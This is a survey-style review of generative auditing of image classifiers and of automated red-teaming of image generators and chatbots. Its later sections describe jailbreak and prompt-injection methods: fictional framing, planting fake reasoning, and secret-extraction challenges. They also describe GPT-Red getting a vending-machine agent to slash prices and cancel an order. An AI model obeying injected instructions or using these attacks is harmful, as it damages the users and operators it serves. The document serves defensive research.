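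Other features may reflect how a clinic collected its images. A thicker grey ring around the cornea, which is common in older people, lowered the predicted blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from an eye screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. X-ray exposure also affected the prediction of abnormality, perhaps because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients. The paper describes the suspect images as over-exposed in one place and under-exposed in another.

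Lang and colleagues state that they did not design the method to assess causality, and Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) repeat the warning in Google's summary of the study. The warning applies mainly to claims about patients. The altered image goes through the classifier, so if the score rises when the generator thickens the eyeliner, something in that edit raised it. But the edit can't show why eyeliner and low haemoglobin go together, or whether diabetes makes eyelids paler. Lang and colleagues present the panel's explanations as hypotheses for further study.

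The panel couldn't make sense of some of the features. Lang and colleagues also note that StyleGAN works best on standardised images and can struggle with ordinary photographs of skin, where the background, lighting and camera angle vary.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used a different kind of GAN to audit five classifiers meant to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. A journal published the study later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

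| System | Type | Source of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scanoma | Consumer phone app | Extracted from the app's files |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Consumer phone app | Extracted from the app's files |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model; a later version has approval for use in Europe | Public download |
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic model | Public download |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of a competition winner | Retrained by the auditors |

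The generator G takes an image x and a target range c for the classifier's output, such as 0.9 to 1. Training pushes it to meet three requirements:

- G(x, c) looks like a real image.
- The classifier's score for G(x, c) falls close to the middle of the range c.
- Putting the altered image back through the generator, with the original range as the target, approximately recovers x.

DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator in the existing method. The original compared each generated image with real images that received a similar score from the classifier. If melanomas in the training set tended to appear on older skin, for example, the generator could age the skin to match those images, even if the classifier ignored age. The new discriminator compares generated images with all real images, which removes this reason to age the skin.

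The audit then had four stages.

1. Train a separate generator for each of the five systems on each of two image collections, making ten in all. One collection had 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and the other had 889 ordinary photographs.
2. Use each original image to make a pair of altered ones, one that the system calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
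3. Discard pairs that fail to get opposite answers or that look artificial. Keep only the originals that pass for all five systems, which left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 photographs.
4. Have two dermatologists independently say which image in each pair looks more like melanoma and list the differences, without knowing which system was involved or how it had classified each image.

This produced 960 pairs. Each set of 20 took about half an hour, which implies about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card. The filtering in the third stage made the systems easier to compare, but the results may not hold for the kinds of image that one or more generators handled badly.

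All five systems responded to features that doctors use. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference. It appeared in most pairs and usually raised the prediction of cancer. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type it had never trained on. Several systems also responded to irregular networks of pigment or to the number of colours in a lesion.

The skin around the lesion mattered too, often in ways with no clear medical basis. More prominent skin grooves were associated with benign answers from Scanoma and ModelDerm. Hair was usually associated with benign answers in dermatoscope images but sometimes with malignant ones in photographs. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) quotes Roxana Daneshjou, one of the auditors, suggesting that a training set might contain many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the results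 for photographs, but the results for dermatoscope images would require the opposite pattern in the training data.

The pinkness of the background was the only feature that DeGrave and colleagues could easily test without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images with a standard formula and ran the systems again. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as in the generated pairs. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change an app's assessment of the same mole.

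The audit could not separate skin tone from lighting. Darker background skin was the second most common difference in the photographs, and it was consistently associated with malignant predictions. The effect was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The darkening sometimes affected all the skin and sometimes only a shadow or the edge of the lesion. The systems might rate moles on darker skin as more dangerous or might respond to dim photographs. The colour test doesn't settle this, because it changed the images' tint but not their lightness. Both possibilities are worrying for people with darker skin, who often get worse photographs from standard camera settings.

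The number of pairs in which a feature differs is also only a rough guide to its importance. Both dermatologists might have missed a subtle change that had a large effect on the classifier, and they could record only differences they could put into words.

### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

Diffusion models can make counterfactual images too. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) use one on pictures of the retina. They prefer it to a GAN because a GAN's latent space tends to mix features of the patient with features of the camera or lighting, and because in earlier StyleGAN work on retinas, signs of disease started to appear in the image before the classifier's output changed.

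The method adds noise to a real retinal image, but stops halfway to pure noise so that the main structures survive. It then removes the noise step by step. At each step, the diffusion model pulls the image towards a realistic retina, the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the chosen diagnosis, and a third term keeps it close to the original. Generating one image took a little over a minute.

Experts couldn't tell the generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they did better than chance on cross-sectional scans. The researchers used their own classifiers, and the intended uses included teaching medical staff and patients.

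The gradients of an ordinary classifier often lead to changes that a person can hardly see, as in a pixel attack. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore combined the classifier's gradient with that of a second classifier, trained to resist such attacks, whose gradients produce more recognisable signs of disease. The resulting image looks more convincing, but it partly reflects the second classifier, which is a drawback when auditing the first.

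A developer can also use counterfactuals to correct a classifier. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for blond hair that was trained on few images of blond men and so treats being male as a sign of not being blond. When a diffusion model guided by this classifier edits an image of a blond woman to make her "not blond", it sometimes produces a blond man. A person, or another model acting as teacher, identifies the hair as still blond. The developer then adds the image to the training set with the label "blond" and retrains the classifier.

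The teacher only has to recognise blond hair, and nobody has to know beforehand that the classifier confuses hair colour with sex. Bender and colleagues report that the method beat alternatives on five datasets, including one for counting follicles in images of rat ovaries. They worked on research models that they could retrain, whereas an outside auditor can't retrain the model being audited.

Diffusion models can also follow written instructions. Havaei's *PRISM* presents one that edits chest X-rays, for example to show the same patient without a disease. Written instructions are useful for testing a feature the tester already has in mind, but not for finding features that nobody has named.

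### Does the image reflect the classifier or the generator?

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) objects that all these methods use one black box to explain another. If the generator darkens the skin around a lesion, the classifier may be responding to the skin. Or the generator may have learned that dark lesions and dark skin go together, and changed both when only the lesion affected the classification.

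Kelly and colleagues tested existing GAN and diffusion methods on two research classifiers, one for brain tumours and one for skin cancer. The GAN's altered images resembled each other much more closely than the originals did. The GAN had apparently learned to make nearly the same change to every image, so an auditor would learn little about individual images from it. Both methods were trained with their default settings, and the brain scans came from only 110 patients, so other generators may do better. Still, the result is reason for caution about the dermatology audit's findings on ordinary photographs, because its generators were trained on only 889 of them.

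Despite this objection, the classifier still labels the altered image differently, however the image was produced. It remains uncertain which of the visible changes caused this, and whether other features that the generator didn't change also matter.

DeGrave and colleagues remove some of the uncertainty by comparing opposed pairs. If a generator blurs the hair in every image it makes, the benign and malignant versions will both have blurred hair, and the dermatologists won't record a difference. But if it darkens the skin whenever it darkens the lesion, only the malignant version will have darker skin, and the pair will be misleading. The redesigned discriminator makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. DeGrave and colleagues also retrained some generators and found that the same features changed, so the findings aren't an accident of one training run. Retraining wouldn't remove a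 bias that comes from the training images, though.

The best check on a generator's finding is to change the feature without the generator, as the colour shift did for tint. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a more direct test, in which other researchers compared a skin cancer system's output before and after they drew on patients' skin with surgical ink. The ink changed the output, even though the system was approved for use in Europe. Such tests work only for features that a tester can change in isolation. DeGrave and colleagues had no reliable way to add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else, so most of their findings still rest on the generated pairs.

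Kelly and colleagues propose doing without a generator altogether. Their method changes an image from "healthy" to "diseased" as follows.

1. For each training image that the classifier calls diseased, find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that answer. A program called ReX does this by covering parts of the image and querying the classifier on the rest.
2. Find the diseased image most similar to the healthy one under test.
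3. Mark a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the important pixels in the diseased one.
4. Move the pixel values inside the rectangle towards those of the important pixels, one step at a time, and query the classifier after each step. If the answer never changes, try a larger rectangle.

The best version changed the classifier's answer for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images while keeping the visible difference from the original within a set limit. On the LPIPS scale, that limit was 0.25 for the brain scans and a looser 0.48 for the skin images. The GAN and diffusion methods needed larger changes, although on skin images they succeeded more often once the limit was loose enough.

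These edits show more directly what the classifier will accept, but they are harder to interpret. A rectangle of altered brightness may not look like anything found in a patient, so a doctor may be unable to say what feature it represents. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need medical realism, because a meaningless change that produces a diagnosis is a fault worth finding. That is true, but a developer also needs to know which ordinary photographs will cause errors, and a realistic generator is more useful for that. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find their images helpful.

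### Why outsiders have trouble running these audits

To train a generator or guide a diffusion model with a classifier, researchers need the classifier's gradient, which they normally can't compute without its weights. DeGrave and colleagues could not audit several prominent skin cancer systems because the developers declined to share the weights. ModelDerm's developers withheld its latest version because they planned to sell it.

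The two consumer apps were available for testing because they run on the phone, so anyone who downloads them also downloads the model, though extracting it may or may not be legal. Testers can't get a classifier this way if the company keeps it on its own servers, so audits of this kind will tend to cover whichever systems testers can obtain.

Even with the model files, DeGrave and colleagues had to rebuild parts of the systems. ModelDerm adjusts each image's contrast in a way that blocks the gradient, so they replaced that step with an approximation. They also changed how Smart Skin Cancer Detection crops and resizes its images. In one comparison, the rebuilt version's outputs had a correlation of 0.92 with the original's. The audit therefore describes the networks inside the apps more accurately than it describes the apps as people use them.

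A tester without access to the classifier's weights can use Kelly and colleagues' method, which needs only a collection of suitable images and the classifier's answers to many queries. The tester could also train the generator against a substitute model, as in AdvGAN, but would then have to check every feature on the real target.

For faces, AttFind may be enough by itself. It needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients, and it worked almost as well with an ordinary StyleGAN2 as with one trained on the classifier. Trying each of StyleGAN2's 9,088 style settings in both directions takes 18,176 queries per face. At the $0.001 per query that Na and colleagues paid Clarifai, this would cost about $18 per face, or $1,800 for a sample of 100.

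## How are generative methods used to find failures in image generators and language models?

A classifier's answers can be checked against labels, but testing an image generator or a chatbot requires a judge to score the outputs, because there is no single right picture of a bedroom or right reply to a question. The judge can be a person, an image classifier or another language model. Large automated tests mostly use models as judges, and the models' mistakes can look like failures of the system being tested.

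Automated searches have found many failures in both image generators and language models. Most published tests used research models or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest result of 2026 comes from OpenAI, which trained an attacker against its own commercial models and also tried it on an AI agent in live use. Trained attackers tend to end up repeating a few tricks. Automated judges also make enough errors that the attackers' measured success rates need checking by hand.

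### Objects that a GAN leaves out

Some failures don't show in any single output. If a generator never draws people, each of its pictures may still look fine. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for such gaps by comparing 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones from the collection that the GAN had learned from. A segmentation network assigned every pixel to one of 336 classes, such as "bed" or "curtain". They then compared the area that each class covered, and summed up the difference in one number:

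FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ is the average number of pixels in each class, Σ is the covariance matrix of those numbers, and g and t stand for the generated and training images. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is zero if the averages and covariances match.

Images from three research GANs trained on bedrooms differed from real bedroom images by scores of 428.4 (WGAN-GP), 85.2 (Progressive GAN) and 22.6 (StyleGAN). Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's score was about four times what chance would explain. StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

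Bau and colleagues used inversion on photographs containing objects that the generator leaves out, to see what happens to those objects. A poor reconstruction might only mean that the inversion failed, so they searched for an input to the generator's later layers instead of a latent vector for the whole network. The later layers can produce any image that the whole generator can, so if they can't reproduce an object, the generator can't either. On generated images, for which a perfect answer exists, this search was more than 99% accurate.

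When Progressive GAN reconstructed churches, it left out the people and fences in front of them rather than drawing them badly. The GAN neglected people even though they were more common than fountains in the training photographs of churches, so rarity doesn't explain the omissions. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes the problem in terms of precision, the ability to make plausible images, and recall, the ability to cover the full variety of the data. A generator can achieve high precision by drawing a few kinds of image well.

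### Searching for prompts and latent vectors that fail

A judge can check a text-to-image system's output against the prompt, since a request for a cat should produce a cat. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build SAGE, a search for failing prompts described in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*. Its prompts all begin by asking for a photo of a named object, and a group of image classifiers checks whether the object appears.

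1. A language model proposes words that could come next in the prompt.
2. The gradient of the classifiers' score, traced back through the image generator, shows which direction of change would most reduce the object's score.
3. SAGE adds the proposed word closest to that direction.
4. The process repeats up to ten times, or until the sentence is complete.

A second search leaves the prompt alone and makes small changes to the latent vector, the random noise from which a diffusion model starts.

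At first the search mostly found pictures that fooled the classifiers, and only 32.5% of the apparent failures in 40 trial searches were real. Adding a classifier trained on the outlines of objects raised that share to 77.5%. Song and colleagues had the same problem earlier, when they used one classifier to check images meant to fool another.

The table shows the percentage of searches that human annotators judged to have found a failure. The standard searches were a basic gradient attack for latent vectors and a word-by-word search for prompts.

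| Generator | Latent vectors, standard | Latent vectors, SAGE | Prompts, standard | Prompts, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 12.5 | 80.7 | 6.4 | 59.8 |
| DeepFloyd | 11.3 | 74.6 | 3.5 | 52.1 |
| GLIDE | not tested | 88.9 | not tested | 70.7 |

SAGE's latent search succeeded every time according to the classifiers, but about a fifth of its successes on Stable Diffusion were classifier errors. A prompt counted as a failure if more than 10% of its 100 images lacked the object. That is a low threshold, but for the Stable Diffusion prompts that met it, an average of 67.5% of images lacked the object.

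Many failing prompts were ordinary sentences. Verbs unexpectedly caused errors. When a prompt described a cat fighting a fish, 97% of the images had no cat, although the generator usually drew both animals when asked for a cat and a fish side by side. Numbers, viewpoints and parts of objects also caused errors.

Most of the latent failures could happen to an ordinary user. Only 12.7% of the latent vectors SAGE found for Stable Diffusion 2.1 were unlikely to come up by chance, compared with 75.0% of those found by the standard search. For some object categories that SAGE identified as weak, the object was missing from 2.7% of the images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from a plain prompt with random sampling, 9.2% for version 1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE.

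Liu and colleagues tested only downloadable models, all of which are now old. SAGE needs the generator's gradients, so a tester could try the prompts it finds on a commercial service but couldn't run the search there.

### Auditing who appears in the images

Demographic audits don't need gradients, which makes deployed services easier to include. The tester sends a fixed grid of prompts and counts who appears.

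*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), one of the largest studies, covers 27 text-to-image systems, including deployed services from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Midjourney. The researchers asked each system for a person facing the camera, combining 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations. They generated five images per combination, or 1,120 per system and 30,240 in all. Further prompts left out one of the terms to show whom a system draws by default, bringing the total to 51,300. The researchers used the commercial services at their default settings, so they tested roughly what a customer gets.

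Smaller samples make comparisons much less certain. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), 84.5% of the people that open models drew for five occupations were male, compared with 68.5% for OpenAI's GPT-image-1. But the researchers generated only 20 images per occupation with GPT-image-1, so its figure for a single occupation could be off by about 20 percentage points. They also used only one prompt wording for that model.

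Deciding what the numbers should be is harder. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, finds that many audits use equal representation as their standard without justifying it, while others use employment statistics. The choice of standard can reverse a result. GPT-image-1 made 35% of its nurses male, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* rates this as better than the 40% to 42% from three open models. That ranking makes sense only under a standard other than an even split, such as the actual makeup of the profession.

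Users can't always correct the bias through their prompts. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two commercial image models, cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which explicitly prompting for the opposite of a stereotype had only a limited effect.

### Language models as attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for testing chatbots automatically. One language model writes a test question, the target replies, and a classifier evaluates the reply. The target was a DeepMind research chatbot based on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Gopher also wrote the questions, and the classifier was a smaller version of Gopher trained to recognise offensive text.

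Perez and colleagues simply asked the attacker model for a list of questions. It wrote 500,000, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies from the chatbot. In other runs, the chatbot repeated private training data or gave out real people's phone numbers as its own.

The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible had scored well. Fixing that one weakness would have removed most of the failures the attacker had produced.

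### Rewarding new attacks

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the reward so that repetition no longer paid. Their attacker π writes a prompt x, the target replies with y, and training maximises the average of

R(y) − β·D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E·log π(x) + Σ λᵢ·Bᵢ(x)

- R(y) is the judge's score for how toxic the reply is.
- D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) measures how far the attacker has moved from an ordinary language model, π_ref. Subtracting it keeps the prompts close to natural language. Perez and colleagues used a similar penalty.
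- −log π(x) is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, so it rewards randomness.
- Each Bᵢ(x) is a novelty reward, which falls when the prompt resembles earlier ones. One compares wording and the other compares meaning.

The weights β, λ_E and λᵢ balance the terms. Randomness alone helped little, because an attacker can choose at random among the same few tricks. The novelty rewards depend on a record of everything the attacker has tried, so a trick earns a smaller reward each time the attacker repeats it.

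In tests on research and open-weight models, Hong and colleagues' new attacker, a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters, produced more varied prompts than earlier methods and was at least as effective. It also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, an open-weight model that had given no toxic replies in its developers' own test.

The judge may have inflated that count. The four example replies in the main text are confused, but few people would call them toxic. One, which the judge gave a 94% probability of being toxic, tells the user that a language model can't become a doctor. Another denies that college football exists.

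Novelty rewards can also destabilize training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity reward sometimes improved both the variety and success of attacks, but made other runs collapse and produce very poor attackers. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) describes an alternative training method that aims to sample many high-scoring attacks rather than converge on the best one.

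### Training the attacker and defender together

An attacker can reuse the same trick indefinitely against a fixed target, so self-play trains the target as well. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model acts as both attacker and target.

1. As the attacker, the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious.
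2. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate judge model labels the request as harmful or not, the answer as harmful or not, and the answer as a refusal or not.
4. Training rewards the attacker for a harmful answer or for the refusal of a harmless request. The defender's reward for these outcomes is the exact opposite.

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything.

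In the simplest form of the game, the attacker tries to minimize the expected value of the judge's score for the defender's answer, and the defender tries to maximize it. A plain refusal scores zero. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy. The defender could always refuse, so its average score must be at least zero. The attacker could switch to any prompt, so no prompt can push the score below that average. Every answer therefore scores at least zero, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues count as safe. Like the convergence proof for GANs, this result describes an equilibrium that real training may never reach, and it guarantees only that the judge would call the answers safe.

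Self-RedTeam was tested on open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training. WildJailbreak is a fixed collection of disguised harmful requests, and X-Teaming is an automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | X-Teaming, before | X-Teaming, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
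| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 53.9 | 88 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 48.9 | 88 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 76 | 66 |

The two larger models improved much less against the adaptive attacker than against the fixed collection. Self-RedTeam generated only single-message attacks, so the defender had no training in resisting pressure over a whole conversation.

Other researchers train two separate models instead, as in *MAGIC* (2026). *ACEA* (2026) explains that separating the models avoids conflict between the two training goals.

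### How self-play differs from a GAN

The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) traces this kind of self-play training back to the GAN. Both have a similar structure, but self-play divides the discriminator's work among several parts.

| Function | GAN | Language-model self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Producing candidates | Generator | Attacker |
| Scoring them | Discriminator | Judge, usually fixed |
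| Improving in response | Discriminator | Defender |
| Keeping outputs natural | Discriminator, by comparison with real data | Penalty for moving away from an ordinary language model |
| Information used for training | Gradient through the discriminator | Score only |

Reinforcement learning needs only a score, so an attacker with black-box access to a target can train against it. But AdvGAN needed a substitute model when the target's gradients weren't available.

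The other important difference is that an attacker has no collection of real examples to match. A GAN's generator is supposed to match a collection of real images, so collapse, in which it produces one image over and over, is a failure of training. If an attacker's reward depends only on success, repeating its best attack is an ideal strategy, and diversity has to come from something else, such as a novelty reward, the penalty for unnatural text or a defender that learns.

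### Does a learning defender prevent collapse?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that attacks were more varied with self-play, in which the defender is trained alongside the attacker. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic, out of 35 known ones, accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained attackers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attack relative to others written for the same request. The attacks became less varied even when the defender learned too, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem.

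Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of attack diversity in three runs with a pair of open-weight models. After 24 attacker updates, the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same request had fallen by 37% to 39% from its value before training. Meanwhile, the share of 26 test requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a thought experiment grew from 14.4% of successes early in training to 63.2% at the end.

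In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell, so a short test could have missed the decline. How much diversity fell is less certain than that it fell. Attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more similar. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss to between 28% and 32%. Tava also used interim results to decide when to stop, which makes the reported margins of error too narrow.

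These findings don't directly contradict those for Self-RedTeam. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed defender, while Tava compared a trained attacker with an untrained one and had no fixed-defender run. Self-play may slow the loss of diversity without stopping it. The two studies also used different training methods and gave attackers their requests in different ways.

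### Tests of commercial models

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained attackers directly against GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, because attacks trained against a strong target transferred better to other models. GPT-4.1 judged its own replies during training, but they used a different judge for the final evaluation.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI, which trained an attacker model using about as much computing power as the final training stage of its recent commercial models. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It can try an attack on the target, see the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version.

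In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made it adapt to each one. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. This variety came from the range of targets, without the explicit reward for variety that Hong and colleagues needed.

GPT-Red found working attacks on all of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models, and it found more attacks than human testers had in the same scenarios. Wallace and colleagues also tried it on a live agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on,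 which an outside attacker might lack. These three successes on one machine show that such attacks can work outside a laboratory, but they are too few to show how often.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios kept out of that training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against the new model. That is good evidence of resistance to GPT-Red, but a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection written by people, though they wrote those attacks against older models.

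### When the judge is wrong

It is hard to tell whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four models widely used to judge harmfulness with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

The researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already classified as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22%, although the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be reversed. Selecting replies this way made the test unusually hard, and the test can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed. But without human checks, these replies would all be counted as successes.

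Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes, because small error rates add up over many tries, as they did with the fingerprint matchers. One of the tested attacks allows up to 10,000 attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success over that many attempts.

An attacker trained on a judge's score can also learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly. Tava's attacker was rewarded using scores from the HarmBench classifier, one of the four judges in the audit, and Tava acknowledges that how the classifier scores responses may have contributed to the shift towards fictional framing. Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked for this by scoring their defenders with judges not used in training, and still found improvements.

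Smaller checks show that judges can err in either direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept speech, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 500 replies and missed three harmful ones. The false alarms were refusals that went on to discuss the dangerous topic safely. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed 26 harmful replies out of 270 and wrongly flagged ten. The first study's attack success rates are therefore probably too high and the second's too low.

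Human raters don't always find it clear whether a reply is harmful either. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters examined 240 replies, including many chosen because automated judges had classified them differently. After discussing their differences, the raters still classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly harmful. Of the other 132, GPT-4o classified 103 the same way as the raters, and Llama-Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, matched them on 102.

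*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. If the reported rate is 60% and people confirm half of the "harmful" verdicts, the corrected rate is 30%. Precision varies with the attack and the target, so testers need human labels from their own experiment. The correction doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed.

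## What do generative probes add to manual red-teaming, and what do they miss?

Manual red-teaming is slow and finds only what the testers think to try. Trained attacker models and image generators can try far more inputs, and in two direct comparisons automated testers succeeded more often than people did. But both comparisons gave the testers a fixed goal. People are harder to replace when someone has to decide what counts as harm, or whether a particular output is harmful in context.

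A long list of failures also doesn't show how often users meet them, and measuring that takes a different kind of test. In the documented crimes against face checks, the attackers seem to have used ready-made tools rather than generators trained against the target system.

### People and programs on the same tasks

Red-teaming has no standard measure of success, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out, so people and machines are easiest to compare on tasks with a definite solution. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) used 400 days of records from Crucible, a free site run by their company, Dreadnode, where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user must make a language model reveal a secret string, so the site can confirm a success without a fallible judge.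 The targets were purpose-built exercises rather than products, though they ran on commercially hosted models.

Users could type into a chat window or send prompts from a program. Mulla and colleagues used the volume, timing and content of the messages to infer which method users had chosen. In the table, a case is one user attempting one of the 30 challenges.

| Method | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
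| By hand | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| By program | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

This large gap doesn't measure what generative methods add. Many of the programs simply worked through variations of an attack. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, against 8.0 by hand, and Mulla and colleagues used the number of attempts as one sign that a session was automated, so the table partly compares users who kept going with users who stopped early. Users also chose their own method, and those who could write a program were probably more skilled. The choice of challenge doesn't seem to explain the gap, because automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of these had few automated users.

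One user got a model to reveal a secret on the twelfth attempt by asking it for the answer to a riddle. A program attacking a different challenge got the contents of a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, with a request that misspelled the table's name. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have abandoned that approach after a few dozen failures.

Successful users took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with a program. But few people will write a program for a challenge they can solve in a minute or two, so programs were mostly used on harder ones. Users who combined the methods did worse than those who used only a program, perhaps because people turned to a program after failing by hand, so the combined cases included more of the hard challenges. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find a promising approach and then use programs to explore it, but their data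 don't show that this works best.

In a more controlled comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested OpenAI's trained attacker GPT-Red and human testers on the same prompt-injection scenarios and the same target, OpenAI's own GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

Some of that advantage probably comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never generates.

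### Harms that nobody listed

In both comparisons, someone had already decided what counted as a failure. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that people need to make this decision. They work on Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 of the company's models and applications by October 2024. Their paper reports their experience, and they didn't run automated tests alongside their own to see what the automated ones would have missed. Still, some of their cases would be hard to turn into a score for a machine to maximise.

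In one operation, the team posed as users in distress, such as someone who had just lost a relative, and held long conversations with a chatbot. Whether a reply was harmful depended on how a grieving person would take it, and the team was still working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for judging this. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team has had to ask specialists.

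In another case, a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and an attacker could reach the company's internal resources by uploading a crafted file. A generator trained to fool the application's AI model would not have tested for this flaw, because it was in the ordinary software around the model.

People can also notice harms they weren't looking for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. An automated search needs a score to guide it, and testers won't write a score for a failure they haven't imagined. Once someone has noticed the failure, an automated test could compare the model's voice with the user's in thousands of conversations.

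Automated probes can find new methods of attack. GPT-Red learned to plant text that looked like the target's own reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. Wallace and colleagues report that this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, though another group discovered it at about the same time. But people had supplied the goal, such as stealing a user's data. StylEx came closer to open-ended discovery when it showed that a classifier for low haemoglobin responded to eyeliner, but a panel of people still had to recognise the eyeliner and suggest why it mattered.

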